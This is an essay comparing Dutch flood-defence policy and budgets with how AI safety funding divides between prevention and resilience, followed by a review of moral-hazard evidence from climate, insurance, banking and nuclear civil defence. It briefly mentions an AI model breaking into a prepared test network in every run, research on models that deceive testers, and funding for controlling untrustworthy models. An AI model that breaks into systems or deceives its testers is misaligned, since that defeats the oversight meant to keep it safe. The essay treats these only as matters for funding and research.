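New standards took effect in January 2017. The old ones required a dike to withstand a water level of a given rarity. The new ones limit the yearly chance that a stretch of dike fails and the land behind it floods, mostly to somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. The limit for each stretch depends on costs and benefits, on how many people one flood could kill, and on a minimum level of protection for everyone behind the dikes, whose chance of dying in a flood should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year by 2050.

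That minimum takes account of evacuation. If a flood killed 1 percent of the people present and nobody could leave in time, the dike could fail at most once in 1,000 years. If half of them could leave, the limit would be once in 500 years. Good evacuation plans can therefore replace some dike strength, though they replace the least in the densely populated west, where a storm gives little warning and the roads would soon fill up.

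Dike managers had strengthened 224 kilometres under the current programme by the end of 2024. About 1,400 kilometres remain, at an estimated cost of €14–23 billion, so the managers need to average 54 kilometres a year to finish by 2050. About 67 percent of the dike sections managed by the national government met the standard in a first assessment completed in 2021, the Delta Programme reported.

In July 2021 extreme rain hit Limburg and neighbouring parts of Germany and Belgium. It killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium and none in the Netherlands, where it caused an estimated €350–600 million in damage. Dikes along the Meuse largely held. Much of the damage was in places like Valkenburg, on a small tributary where the strict national flood protection standards do not apply. Walls high enough for such a storm would be hard to fit into a narrow valley town, so the case for resilience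 was stronger there than on the coast. Government advisers afterwards recommended regional stress tests, in which local authorities work out what an extreme downpour would do to their area.

### What the money buys now

The latest edition of the national programme, from September 2026, is titled *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar*, roughly "from engineered to resilient", which suggests a real change (Deltaprogramma, 2026). According to the official page on the review behind it, measures on the main rivers and coast are useful but not a complete solution, and regional water management and land use also need to change (Deltaprogramma, 2025). Co Verdaas, the delta commissioner who heads the programme, said, "We are not going to make it with technology alone".

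The budget has changed much less. The Delta Fund pays for the national government's water projects, and Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* sets out how the government planned to divide the money.

| Purpose | 2026, € million | Yearly average 2025–2039, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in flood safety | 613 | 582 |
| Operation, maintenance and renewal | 487 | 584 |
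| Water quality | 254 | 104 |
| Fresh water supply | 58 | 15 |
| Experimental projects | 90 | 66 |
| Overheads and other costs | 369 | 340 |
| Unallocated money and reserves | 52 | 248 |
| Total | 1,924 | 1,939 |

Investment in flood safety and the upkeep of existing works together take 57 percent of the 2026 budget. Land use and crisis management have no budget line of their own, though a temporary scheme is providing €200 million for local climate adaptation between 2021 and 2027. In July a law added almost €25 million to flood safety investment (Staatsblad, *Wijziging begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026*, 2026). Prevention therefore still takes nearly all the national money aimed at floods.

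The fund is only part of Dutch water spending, which is just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Most of the rest goes through water boards, municipalities and provinces. Municipalities and emergency services pay for much of the second and third layers, so the fund's accounts understate spending on both. The €11 billion also covers fresh water and adapting towns to heavy rain, so it doesn't show how much goes to each layer of flood safety.

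Upkeep is taking a growing share of the fund. Over 2025–2039, running, maintaining and renewing old works is expected to take as much money as investment in flood safety. Extending the budget by a year, to 2039, made about €1.9 billion available, of which about €1.5 billion was needed for continuing commitments such as upkeep. A country should expect this if it builds lasting defences against a danger that won't go away. The share for new projects would shrink further if the total stayed the same. The total is already too small, since the 2026 edition of the Delta Programme put the cost of its measures between 2015 and 2050 at about €38 billion, against an expected budget of €29 billion.

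Verdaas wants water spending to rise to at least 2 percent of GDP, and much of the extra money would go to engineering. In Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), he asked for billions of euros for new pumps at IJmuiden, on the coast west of Amsterdam, and later on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. He also wants preparations to begin for replacing the Maeslantkering, the barrier near Rotterdam that opened in 1997. Planners expect it to be replaced in the second half of this century, after about 50 to 100 years of use. Besides the aging of its steel and concrete, the rising sea is making it obsolete.

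Most of the planned resilience is for hazards that dikes cannot keep out. Governments set aside €800 million for fresh water between 2021 and 2027, mostly to help regions get through droughts, and Verdaas credits these measures with considerably limiting the harm in the dry summer of 2026. Farmers near the coast may have to change crops as salt water seeps into the soil. DutchNews reports that households should expect flooded cellars more often, and that hospitals and power installations will need extra protection from cloudbursts. The new programme also includes work on permanent funding for adapting land use, which suggests that it does not yet have enough.

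Floods from the sea were as permanent a danger in 1958 as they are now, so permanence cannot explain the new emphasis on resilience. The official review points to a climate that is changing faster than planners expected and to competition for scarce land, both of which make prevention more expensive or less effective. This agrees with the earlier result that a longer danger changes the balance between prevention and resilience only if something else changes over the years.

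### Do the second and third layers pay?

Frauke Hoss, Bas Jonkman and Bob Maaskant examined the three layers in 2011 for Dordrecht, a city of about 120,000 people on an island south-east of Rotterdam. Dordrecht seemed well suited to resilience measures, because many residents could not get off the island before a flood. The researchers still found that strengthening the dikes generally reduced the risk more cheaply than adapting buildings or improving the emergency response.

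The polder example helps explain why. Raising the dike by 30 centimetres costs €30 million and halves the chance of a flood. Halving the damage by other means is therefore worth €30 million at most, since the polder could raise the dike instead. Shared among 40,000 homes, that is €750 each, which would pay for very little flood-proofing. The limit is the same whether the danger lasts five years on average or forever. If the danger lasts longer, reducing the damage prevents losses over more years, but a higher dike is also justified, which leaves fewer losses to prevent. In this model the two effects cancel exactly.

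Real dikes need a wider base as they get higher, so each metre costs more than the last. If the danger lasts longer, the case for resilience is therefore somewhat stronger, but probably not enough to overturn the Dordrecht result.

*The Safety Chain* (Ruben Jongejan, Bas Jonkman and Han Vrijling, 2012) criticises the common idea that every layer deserves similar attention. Unlike a strong link in a chain, a strong first layer of flood safety can make up for weak ones behind it. A country should spend where each euro reduces risk the most, even if some layers get little money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to fund the layer whose chance of failure can be halved the most times leads to the same conclusion.

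Whether a house is worth raising can vary within a single city, because some areas flood more often than others. Suppose raising a new house costs €20,000 and saves €100,000 in a flood. Behind a dike with a yearly flood chance of 1 in 2,000, this saves €50 a year on average, worth about €1,700 today. Part of Dordrecht's historic harbour district lies outside the dikes. If the yearly flood chance there were 1 in 50, the same work would save €2,000 a year on average, worth about €67,000 today.

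One good argument for the other layers is that engineers may be wrong about the dike. If there were a 5 percent chance that the dike in the example really fails once in 100 years, the average flood chance would roughly double. Raising the house would then be worth about €3,250, still much less than it costs. The argument is stronger for cheap measures, such as evacuation plans and keeping a hospital's generator off the ground floor. These measures also save lives, which matters more in a place people cannot leave.

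### The levee effect

Dikes and other flood works can encourage people to build on floodplains, which researchers now call the levee effect. The American geographer Gilbert White warned about it in the 1940s. The best Dutch evidence is *Do Floods Have Permanent Effects?* (2014), in which Trond Husby and colleagues compared population growth in places that flooded in 1953 with growth elsewhere. The flood immediately reduced population growth but had little long-term effect on it. The Delta Works raised growth over the long term, so more people ended up living in flood-prone areas.

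Hans de Moel and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the urban area exposed to flooding from the sea and the main rivers grew sixfold during the twentieth century and might double again in the twenty-first. Much of that growth would have happened without better dikes, because Dutch towns grew on high ground too. Husby and colleagues' study is more convincing about the cause because it compared similar places before and after the works, but it covers only one episode in one country.

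Dikes can still be worth building despite the levee effect. Even if a dike that makes floods ten times rarer attracted six times as much property, the expected yearly loss would still fall by 40 percent. But the flood that eventually came would do six times the damage, and the government would have a good reason to raise the dike again. Later generations would then have to keep adding protection, much as Eijgenraam's calculation requires the flood chance to keep falling as wealth grows. Land-use rules are the obvious remedy, and IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* describes pressure on the government to reconsider housing planned in low-lying polders. Because houses last for a century or so, refusing to build them there is a durable form of resilience that costs the treasury very little.

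### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Dutch record is most useful for AI dangers that recur and that people survive, such as criminals attacking hospitals. A health ministry could use Van Dantzig's method to choose the level of protection that minimises its cost plus the expected damage. It could also copy some Dutch institutions. The Delta Fund has a budget up to 2039, the delta commissioner reviews the programme every six years, and water boards collect their own taxes. These arrangements make it harder for a finance minister to cut dike upkeep than it was for California's governor to cut the mobile hospitals. Hospitals may also experience an equivalent of the levee effect if good safeguards make AI agents seem safe and hospitals give them more work as a result.

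AI-assisted attackers adapt to defences, unlike floods. A dike that can hold back a given surge this year can hold back the same surge next year, and the sea is rising by only millimetres a year. In every run, a new AI model broke into the British test network that AISI had spent five months preparing. The €30 million limit on resilience spending in the polder depends on a metre of dike continuing to work. If a hospital had to pay to halve its risk of a break-in, and pay again a year later because attackers had better tools, offline backups would be a much better purchase than raised houses are in Dordrecht.

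Dutch engineers can also use coastal records going back to the nineteenth century to estimate how often high water comes, although estimating the frequency of a once-in-10,000-year storm still takes a lot of extrapolation. Records of AI incidents cover a few years, and most of the systems involved are already out of date. A ministry that used Van Dantzig's formula for hospital attacks would have to guess both the starting risk and how much each extra million spent reduces it.

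The 1953 flood killed about 1 in 6,000 Dutch people, and the survivors rebuilt. Van Dantzig's formula assumes this kind of recovery, because it counts the damage from a flood in year 50 whether or not there was one in year 10. After a terminal AI failure, there would be no later losses to count and nobody to pay for repairs. The formula still gives some guidance for very large losses, because the acceptable chance of a flood falls in proportion to the damage it would do. For a failure that resilience cannot soften, this again favours prevention, if anyone can find a measure that reduces the chance as reliably as adding a metre to a dike does.

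Dutch dikes protect mainly Dutch people, so one country can pay for them and receive nearly all the benefit. A Dutch rule for AI developers would do little about a model trained and released abroad, but the Netherlands can still patch and back up its own hospitals' computer systems. For a small country, spending on resilience is therefore better value against AI failures than it has been against floods, even if the danger turns out to be short.

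## How is AI safety money split between prevention and resilience?

No published study appears to measure how AI safety money divides between prevention and resilience. Funders sort their grants by cause, such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear war, and rarely report whether a project takes effect before or after a failure. A rough estimate from what they do publish is that probably between 1 and 7 percent of private funders' AI safety grants in 2025 went to resilience, counting response as resilience. Adding related spending, such as biosecurity and government medical stockpiles, can raise the figure to 40 percent.

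### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 percent of AI safety money in 2025. Known until that year as Open Philanthropy, it gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people to work on the problem), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That was up from $168 million in 2024, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

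The figures for the other funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a platform where donors choose projects in public. Many of the figures are best guesses. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
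| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 64 (all causes) |
| Four smaller funders | 32 | 72 |
| Four other funders | 0 or not given | 166 |
| Total | about 500 | about 1,850 |

The totals include some double counting because several of these funders also give through one another. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's own 2025 figure at $409 million, but that includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

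In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and recommended about $34.3 million in grants. A published breakdown by cause shows that about $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $0.16 million to other global catastrophic risks. The rest went to causes ranging from forecasting to fertility. The fund's 2026 round used three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, which are even less useful for telling whether a project works before or after a disaster.

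The widest count of AI safety funding is Manifund's Trace database, which in 2026 listed about $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003. Users can break the total down by cause, but AI assigns most of the cause labels, and some are probably wrong. Manifund also fills gaps with estimates for funders that don't report. Trace has individual records for only 9 percent of its estimated total for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example. Even accurate labels wouldn't separate prevention from resilience, because a study of deceptive models and a drill for shutting one down both count as "AI safety".

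### A low and a high estimate

Technical AI safety research tries to make models behave as intended or to detect when they don't, so it counts as prevention under the rule adopted earlier. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That leaves about $194 million of the $351 million for security and fieldbuilding. The other funders gave about $152 million, but it isn't clear how much of that went to technical research.

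Resilience money could therefore be anywhere in a pool of about $346 million. Most of that pool must also go to prevention, since it pays for work such as protecting models from theft and training new safety researchers. Some of it may support incident reporting or emergency planning. If resilience gets 1 to 10 percent of the pool, that is $3.5 million to $35 million, or 1 to 7 percent of all AI safety grants.

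Both percentages are guesses, but the grants that funders have described fit them fairly well. Coefficient Giving names four large grants in 2026: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models; $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. None of that $308 million is for recovering from a failure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would most likely count shelters or emergency food under "other global catastrophic risks", which received 0.5 percent of its 2025 money.

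Grants from small funders are harder to classify. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes five grants worth about $1.16 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Three of them, worth $763,000, support the testing of AI models, which is clearly prevention. Another $100,000 helps a British think tank defend the country's AI safety institutions against political neglect. The remaining $301,600 goes to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that coordinates about 130 organisations so that they can react together to the next major model release. If that counts as response, the share for response and resilience is 26 percent. Otherwise it is zero, which seems closer because these organisations would mostly work together to influence policy.

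### Public money

The British government's Systemic AI Safety Grants, whose stated purpose is resilience, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Even if all 20 projects were resilience work, prevention would get nearly seven times as much.

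Most of the 20 projects don't seem to be about resilience. Two clearly deal with what happens once something has gone wrong: an Alan Turing Institute study of AI-generated disinformation during security incidents, and a University of Nottingham project on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Five others might help people cope with failures, including one on operators' skills and one on tools for judging whether information is reliable. The other thirteen mostly try to make AI systems safer or protect privacy, for example by certifying agents that control a computer's operating system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the programme's aims as understanding systemic risks, developing safety frameworks and bringing disciplines together, and does not include recovery among them.

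If all the projects received the full £200,000, between £0.4 million and £1.4 million went to response and resilience, or 1 to 5 percent of the two schemes' total. That is close to the estimate for private funders, though not all of the schemes' money is public, because the Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. The estimate stays at about 1 to 7 percent when both schemes are added to the private grants. The American chip maker NVIDIA has also committed computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which is mostly prevention.

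The closest US equivalent to the Alignment Project is AI Forge. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run it with CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. It offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding, controlling and checking AI systems. American spending on recovery comes from separate budgets for disaster relief, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity exercises.

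The EU has a similar division. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most capable models on 2 August 2026, and it relies on outside organisations for much of the testing. Two of the Founders Pledge grants help non-profits measure how readily models manipulate people, on behalf of the AI Office. In January 2025, the European Commission adopted an action plan on hospital cybersecurity that covers recovery from attacks as well as prevention. That plan would help a hospital hit by AI-assisted criminals, but it belongs to health and cyber policy and would not be counted as AI safety spending.

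### What the OpenAI Foundation could change

The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, but could soon be the second-largest funder. In June 2026, Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of them as of 1 November, so outsiders cannot classify them individually.

This rough estimate assumes that each of the programme's four areas gets a quarter of the $130 million. Model safety is prevention, and research on how AI affects young people is not directly prevention or resilience. Zaremba divides the biological work into prevention, detection and defence. If these three get equal amounts and only detection counts as response, 8 percent of the money goes to response and resilience. If biological defence and all the cyber work also count, the share is 42 percent. Classifying the whole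 programme by its name would give 100 percent.

These grants matter mainly because larger ones may follow. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and on curing diseases in the years ahead. If a tenth of that went to recovery measures over ten years, they would receive $250 million a year, equal to half of all AI safety grants in 2025. The foundation has moved slowly so far, paying out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September 2026.

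### How the boundary changes the answer

The estimate of 1 to 7 percent covers only grants labelled AI safety. A funder worried about AI-assisted pandemics would also want to count biosecurity, on which Coefficient Giving spent $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its plan against engineered pandemics consists of protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that are harder to contaminate, detection systems that can pick up any pathogen, and fast development of medical countermeasures. It also funds prevention through work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

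The split of the $65 million among these five lines of work is unknown. If it is equal, detection and countermeasures, which start to help once people are infected, would take two-fifths. Protective equipment and cleaner buildings would add another two-fifths if they are mainly used during an outbreak, but they count as prevention if they stop a release from becoming one. Applying shares of two-fifths and four-fifths to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biosecurity grants gives $27 million to $54 million for response and resilience.

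Including the safety teams inside AI companies moves the estimate back toward prevention, because nearly all of their staff work on it. The companies don't publish what those teams cost. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year, so a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate is $1 billion a year, assuming 500 people at $2 million each.

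Cyber defence is the hardest spending to classify as prevention or resilience. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to help people who defend essential services, with subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support. Spread over five years, that would be $200 million a year, though a discount on a company's own product costs it less than the announced amount. Like the software repairs in Project Glasswing, this help is prevention if the failure is a break-in, and resilience if the failure is that criminals have obtained a powerful hacking model. The table's low estimate excludes this spending, and its high estimate includes all of it.

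Government spending on biodefence is much larger than any of the private programmes. The US health department alone committed about $700 million a year to stockpile supplies between 2015 and 2021, nearly all of it for use after an outbreak or attack. Each row of the table adds one kind of spending to the row above.

| What the total includes | Total, $ million a year | Response and resilience, low | Response and resilience, high |
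|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI safety grants, 2025 | 503 | 1% | 7% |
| Biosecurity grants by two funders | 570 | 5% | 16% |
| Company safety teams (assumed) | 1,570 | 2% | 6% |
| OpenAI's cyber defence commitment | 1,770 | 2% | 16% |
| US medical stockpile purchases | 2,470 | 30% | 40% |

The first row supports the view that resilience is neglected and the last row supports the opposite view, although the spending is the same in both. Adding hospital generators, fire services and flood defences would raise resilience's share further, and continuing to add such items would eventually count almost all public safety spending as preparation for AI.

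The underlying reason for the swing is that most resilience protects against many hazards, so people pay for it without thinking about AI. A hospital wants a generator because of power cuts, whereas nobody outside the AI field has a reason to study whether a model deceives its testers. It therefore makes sense for AI safety funders to put most of their money into prevention, and a low resilience share in the first row isn't evidence of a mistake.

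A better approach is to look for measures that neither side pays for. Hospitals and governments have no tradition of practising how to shut down networks to stop an AI system, or of running a ward for a day without its AI agents. AI safety funders seem to have left most of this work to them. Such drills would be cheap compared with the rest of the field, and spending $3.5 million a year on them would double the low estimate.

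### Climate and nuclear money

Researchers have tracked this kind of split for longer in climate policy. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2023*, by the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative, put climate spending at nearly $1.3 trillion a year on average in 2021 and 2022. About $1.15 trillion went to cutting emissions, $63 billion to adaptation, and $51 billion to projects that did both. Adaptation's share was 5 percent, within the range for resilience's share of AI safety grants. Total climate spending rose to about $1.9 trillion by 2023.

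The resemblance is partly a coincidence. Most of the money for cutting emissions is investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, which earn a return or which buyers want anyway. A sea wall earns its owner nothing, and a farmer who digs a deeper well out of fear of drought rarely reports it as climate finance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only the climate finance that rich countries provide to poorer ones or raise on their behalf. In 2022 that was $115.9 billion, of which $32.4 billion, or 28 percent, was for adaptation. So the climate figures also depend on which spending is counted, and adaptation's share differs by a factor of more than five between the two counts.

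The Paris Agreement says that climate finance for developing countries should aim for a balance between mitigation (prevention) and adaptation (resilience). It does not define "balance" or base it on how long warming will last or what each dollar achieves. AI safety has no such target, which may be preferable if the only available target is an even split.

In nuclear security, the first detonation divides prevention from resilience. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge used this division in *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* (2023), where "right of boom" means everything after the detonation on a timeline, such as hotlines between leaders, plans to keep a war limited, and civil defence. Ruhl found that philanthropists concentrated on preventing the first detonation and spent very little on what comes after. He considers this a serious gap, because a war that stops after two weapons is far less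 destructive than one that continues to thousands.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula partly supports the argument. If funders have already paid for the cheap ways to prevent nuclear war, and hardly anyone has paid for ways to stop one early, the next dollar may well do more good if spent on stopping one early. The same could be true of AI. But this depends on whether someone else is already paying, and governments spend far more than philanthropists on military communications and emergency planning.

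People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, with no agreed end in sight, yet this apparently hasn't led philanthropists to put more money into resilience. This suggests that a long danger isn't enough by itself to change how funders spend, though Ruhl would say that these funders have judged the problem badly.

### Do funders plan for how long the danger will last?

None of the large AI safety funders publicly explains its split between prevention and resilience in terms of how long it expects the danger to last. They do discuss when powerful AI will arrive. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for the case where transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the other AI teams there hedge across different dates. Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity leaders think most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI is far off.

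When the danger starts and how long it lasts are separate questions. Two funders could agree that the worst danger starts in 2029 but disagree about whether it lasts five years or indefinitely. The slow-wearing generator from the earlier arithmetic is worth 4*B* to the funder who expects it to last five years and 20*B* to the one who expects it to last indefinitely.

The date the danger starts mainly affects when funders should buy protection. If a funder bought equipment three years before that date, a generator that loses 4 percent of its usefulness a year would have lost about 12 percent by then, and a detector of AI-generated media that loses 40 percent a year would have lost nearly 80 percent. Funders can therefore buy durable protection early with little loss, but should wait to buy short-lived protection until just before they need it.

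Coefficient Giving favours spending early because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Its best example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that began as a side project of some students. When Coefficient Giving made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, the programme had no permanent full-time staff, and its first group had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

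Training skilled people provides lasting prevention, as long as they stay in the field and their skills remain useful. A funder who expected the danger to last could reasonably train more of them without shifting money to resilience. Coefficient Giving's portfolio may therefore suit a long period of danger better than its tiny share for resilience suggests. But its stated reasons for funding fieldbuilding, that trained people were scarce and that more donors are coming, would also apply to a short one.

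Founders Pledge comes closest to reasoning about duration. It grouped its 2026 grants under two headings, one of which was the durability of institutions. It also supports the campaign to defend Britain's AI safety bodies, because rebuilding them would cost far more than defending them now. This matches the upkeep rule, under which keeping an asset is easier to justify than building it. But the charity bases the timing on British politics and doesn't estimate how many years the country will need those bodies.

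Zaremba's phrase "a permanent discipline" implies that the danger will not end, and so that the budget should favour things that last and include money for their upkeep. The foundation has not said whether its grants follow that pattern.

The length of grants suggests that most funders leave upkeep to others. AI Forge pays for one year, and the British systemic safety projects were to report results over about twelve months. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research runs for two years and its grant to Epoch AI for three. The German investor Jan Beckers has made one of the longest commitments, promising €50 million over three to seven years for people working on problems that include loss of control and cybersecurity. These terms suit research teams, which can apply again, but a hospital with a generator that lasts 25 years would need another funder for at least 18 of them.

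## Does preparing for failures make them more likely?

A hospital that can keep its wards open through a cyberattack has less reason to pay for network security. An AI developer who knows that hospitals can cope may be more willing to release a model that can hack. Psychologists call this risk compensation: people who feel better protected take more risk. Economists call it moral hazard when someone else, such as an insurer, bears part of the loss. If the effect is strong enough, spending on resilience could leave society worse off.

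### How much extra risk cancels the gain

Preparation reduces the harm a failure does. The argument is that the people who control the risk will notice this and accept more risk or spend less on prevention, so failures will happen more often. This holds only if they had been holding back because of the harm. A developer who never cared about hospitals will not care less because the hospitals bought generators. A ransom gang may even lose interest in a hospital that can rebuild its systems without paying, which would make attacks less likely.

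In the earlier example, attacks cost a hospital $1 million a year on average, and a generator halves that. The hospital's average cost returns to $1 million only if the annual chance of an attack doubles from 2 to 4 percent, or rises to 3.8 percent if the generator costs $50,000 a year. In general, preparation that cuts the harm per failure by a fraction *f* breaks even when failures become 1/(1 − *f*) times as frequent. An 11 percent increase in failures would cancel a 10 percent cut in harm, but it would take ten times as many failures to cancel a 90 percent cut.

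Allowing more failures is not always a mistake. If raised houses halved the damage from each flood in the Dutch polder example, the best dike height under Van Dantzig's method would be 30 centimetres lower. Floods would be twice as frequent, but the expected damage would stay the same and the country would save €30 million on the dike. With AI, the savings and the damage may go to different people, as when a developer saves money by testing less and the hospital suffers the extra attacks.

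Terminal failures make the effect much more dangerous, because preparation does not reduce the harm they cause. For example, careless development might make survivable and terminal failures more frequent by the same percentage, while preparation halves the harm only from survivable ones.

| Expected yearly loss from survivable failures | Expected yearly loss from terminal failures | Rise in failures that cancels the gain |
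|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 900 | 5% |

Someone who thinks most of the expected loss lies in extinction should therefore worry about even slight complacency.

### Hearing about a fallback

Climate researchers have long feared that talk of a fallback would weaken support for cutting emissions. The fallback they study most is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. For *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) paid 2,284 Americans to read short texts on several topics, without telling them the study was about climate. One group read about geoengineering, another about ordinary emission cuts, and a third read nothing about climate. Participants could then donate their earnings of up to 30 pence and click on petitions.

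| | Read about geoengineering | Read about emission cuts | Read nothing on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the others was statistically significant. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who donated, but only about 15 percent donated, so that share could still have changed by up to about a third.

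Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested real advertisements for an American environmental group on about 340,000 Facebook users. Among users interested in the environment, 2.2 percent liked the group's page after an advertisement that presented geoengineering as part of "sensible" policy, compared with 2.4 percent after one about clean technology. Only extreme messages made a difference, though liking a page takes very little effort.

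Adapting to climate change resembles installing hospital generators more than geoengineering does. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, showed people a news article about an irrigation technology. Some versions described the technology as protection against drought, and political moderates who read those versions gave climate change a higher priority, perhaps because they were reminded of the danger. A second experiment did not reproduce this, but neither experiment found that reading about adaptation lowered support for cutting emissions.

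In a game where players decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) found that the option of geoengineering generally raised contributions, but that contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and more certain. This is the most worrying result for resilience funders, since it means that surveys about a frightening, half-understood technology may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a fallback they trust. Presentation also matters. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study in which support for emission cuts fell only when the text called geoengineering a "great solution" that left little else to do.

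All of these experiments tested members of the public, who don't set climate policy. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, raised this objection to *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025). He called it a "huge leap" to conclude from such surveys that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. Wagner partly agrees, and told Anthropocene Magazine for *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. However, *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews ocean fertilisation experiments and British climate policy in the 2010s and concludes that the feared effect did not appear, although no government in those years had a working geoengineering system to use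 as an excuse for inaction.

### Insurance

Studies of insurance look at people who make decisions about their own losses. Hudson and Berghäuser (2023), in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures*, interviewed German households 9, 18 and 45 months after a 2013 flood. They found no general sign that insured households neglected precautions, and these households tended to have taken more of them than uninsured ones. However, only 227 of the original 1,652 households answered all three times, and people who have recently been flooded are probably unusually careful. The paper also reviews experiments, which found no moral hazard when policyholders had to pay a large part of any loss themselves, but some when they paid little.

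The best evidence that preparing for failures makes them more likely comes from banking. In the early twentieth century, eight American states insured deposits at state-chartered banks, while national banks there stayed uninsured. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) estimate in *Stealing Deposits* that by 1920 insured banks had gained about 25 percent in deposits because of the insurance and related trends, while national banks in those states had lost about 9 percent. The insured banks lent out more of their assets and held less capital against losses. Depositors punished uninsured banks for taking risks but ignored the same warning signs at insured ones. When farm prices collapsed after the First World War, the insurance systems failed and depositors lost money.

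Calomiris and Chen (2020), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, found that more generous insurance since the 1970s made banks' assets riskier. But a study of American banks between 1994 and 2015 found that reliance on insured deposits generally reduced risk-taking or left it unchanged, according to Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023). Axios also points out that regulation limits how aggressively banks can pursue profits.

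Calomiris and Jaremski describe two schemes from before the Civil War that suggest why results differ. Indiana made a small number of banks liable without limit for one another's debts and let them supervise each other, and its system survived the panic of 1857. New York had every bank pay into a common fund, with little supervision, and the fund failed. Protection seems to encourage recklessness mainly when the people taking the risk can pass their losses on to others and nobody is watching them.

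### Shelters and missile defence

In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to build fallout shelters. That November, nearly 200 academics from the Boston area objected in an open letter in the *New York Times*. They feared that people who believed in shelters would think they could survive a nuclear war, which would make one more likely. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, had argued the opposite in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He thought that a government that cannot protect its own people cannot convincingly threaten to fight for its allies, so civil defence helps to deter attack.

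Both sides expected shelters to make leaders readier to risk war. They disagreed about whether the opponent would then back down.

The dispute over missile defence centred on how a defence would affect retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival can shoot down 90. If the country launches all 1,000, the defence makes little difference. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 900, the country has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the defence stops all but 10. The country may therefore build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. The United States and the Soviet Union largely accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side's defences. President Reagan reopened the argument in 1983 with plans for a shield against Soviet missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

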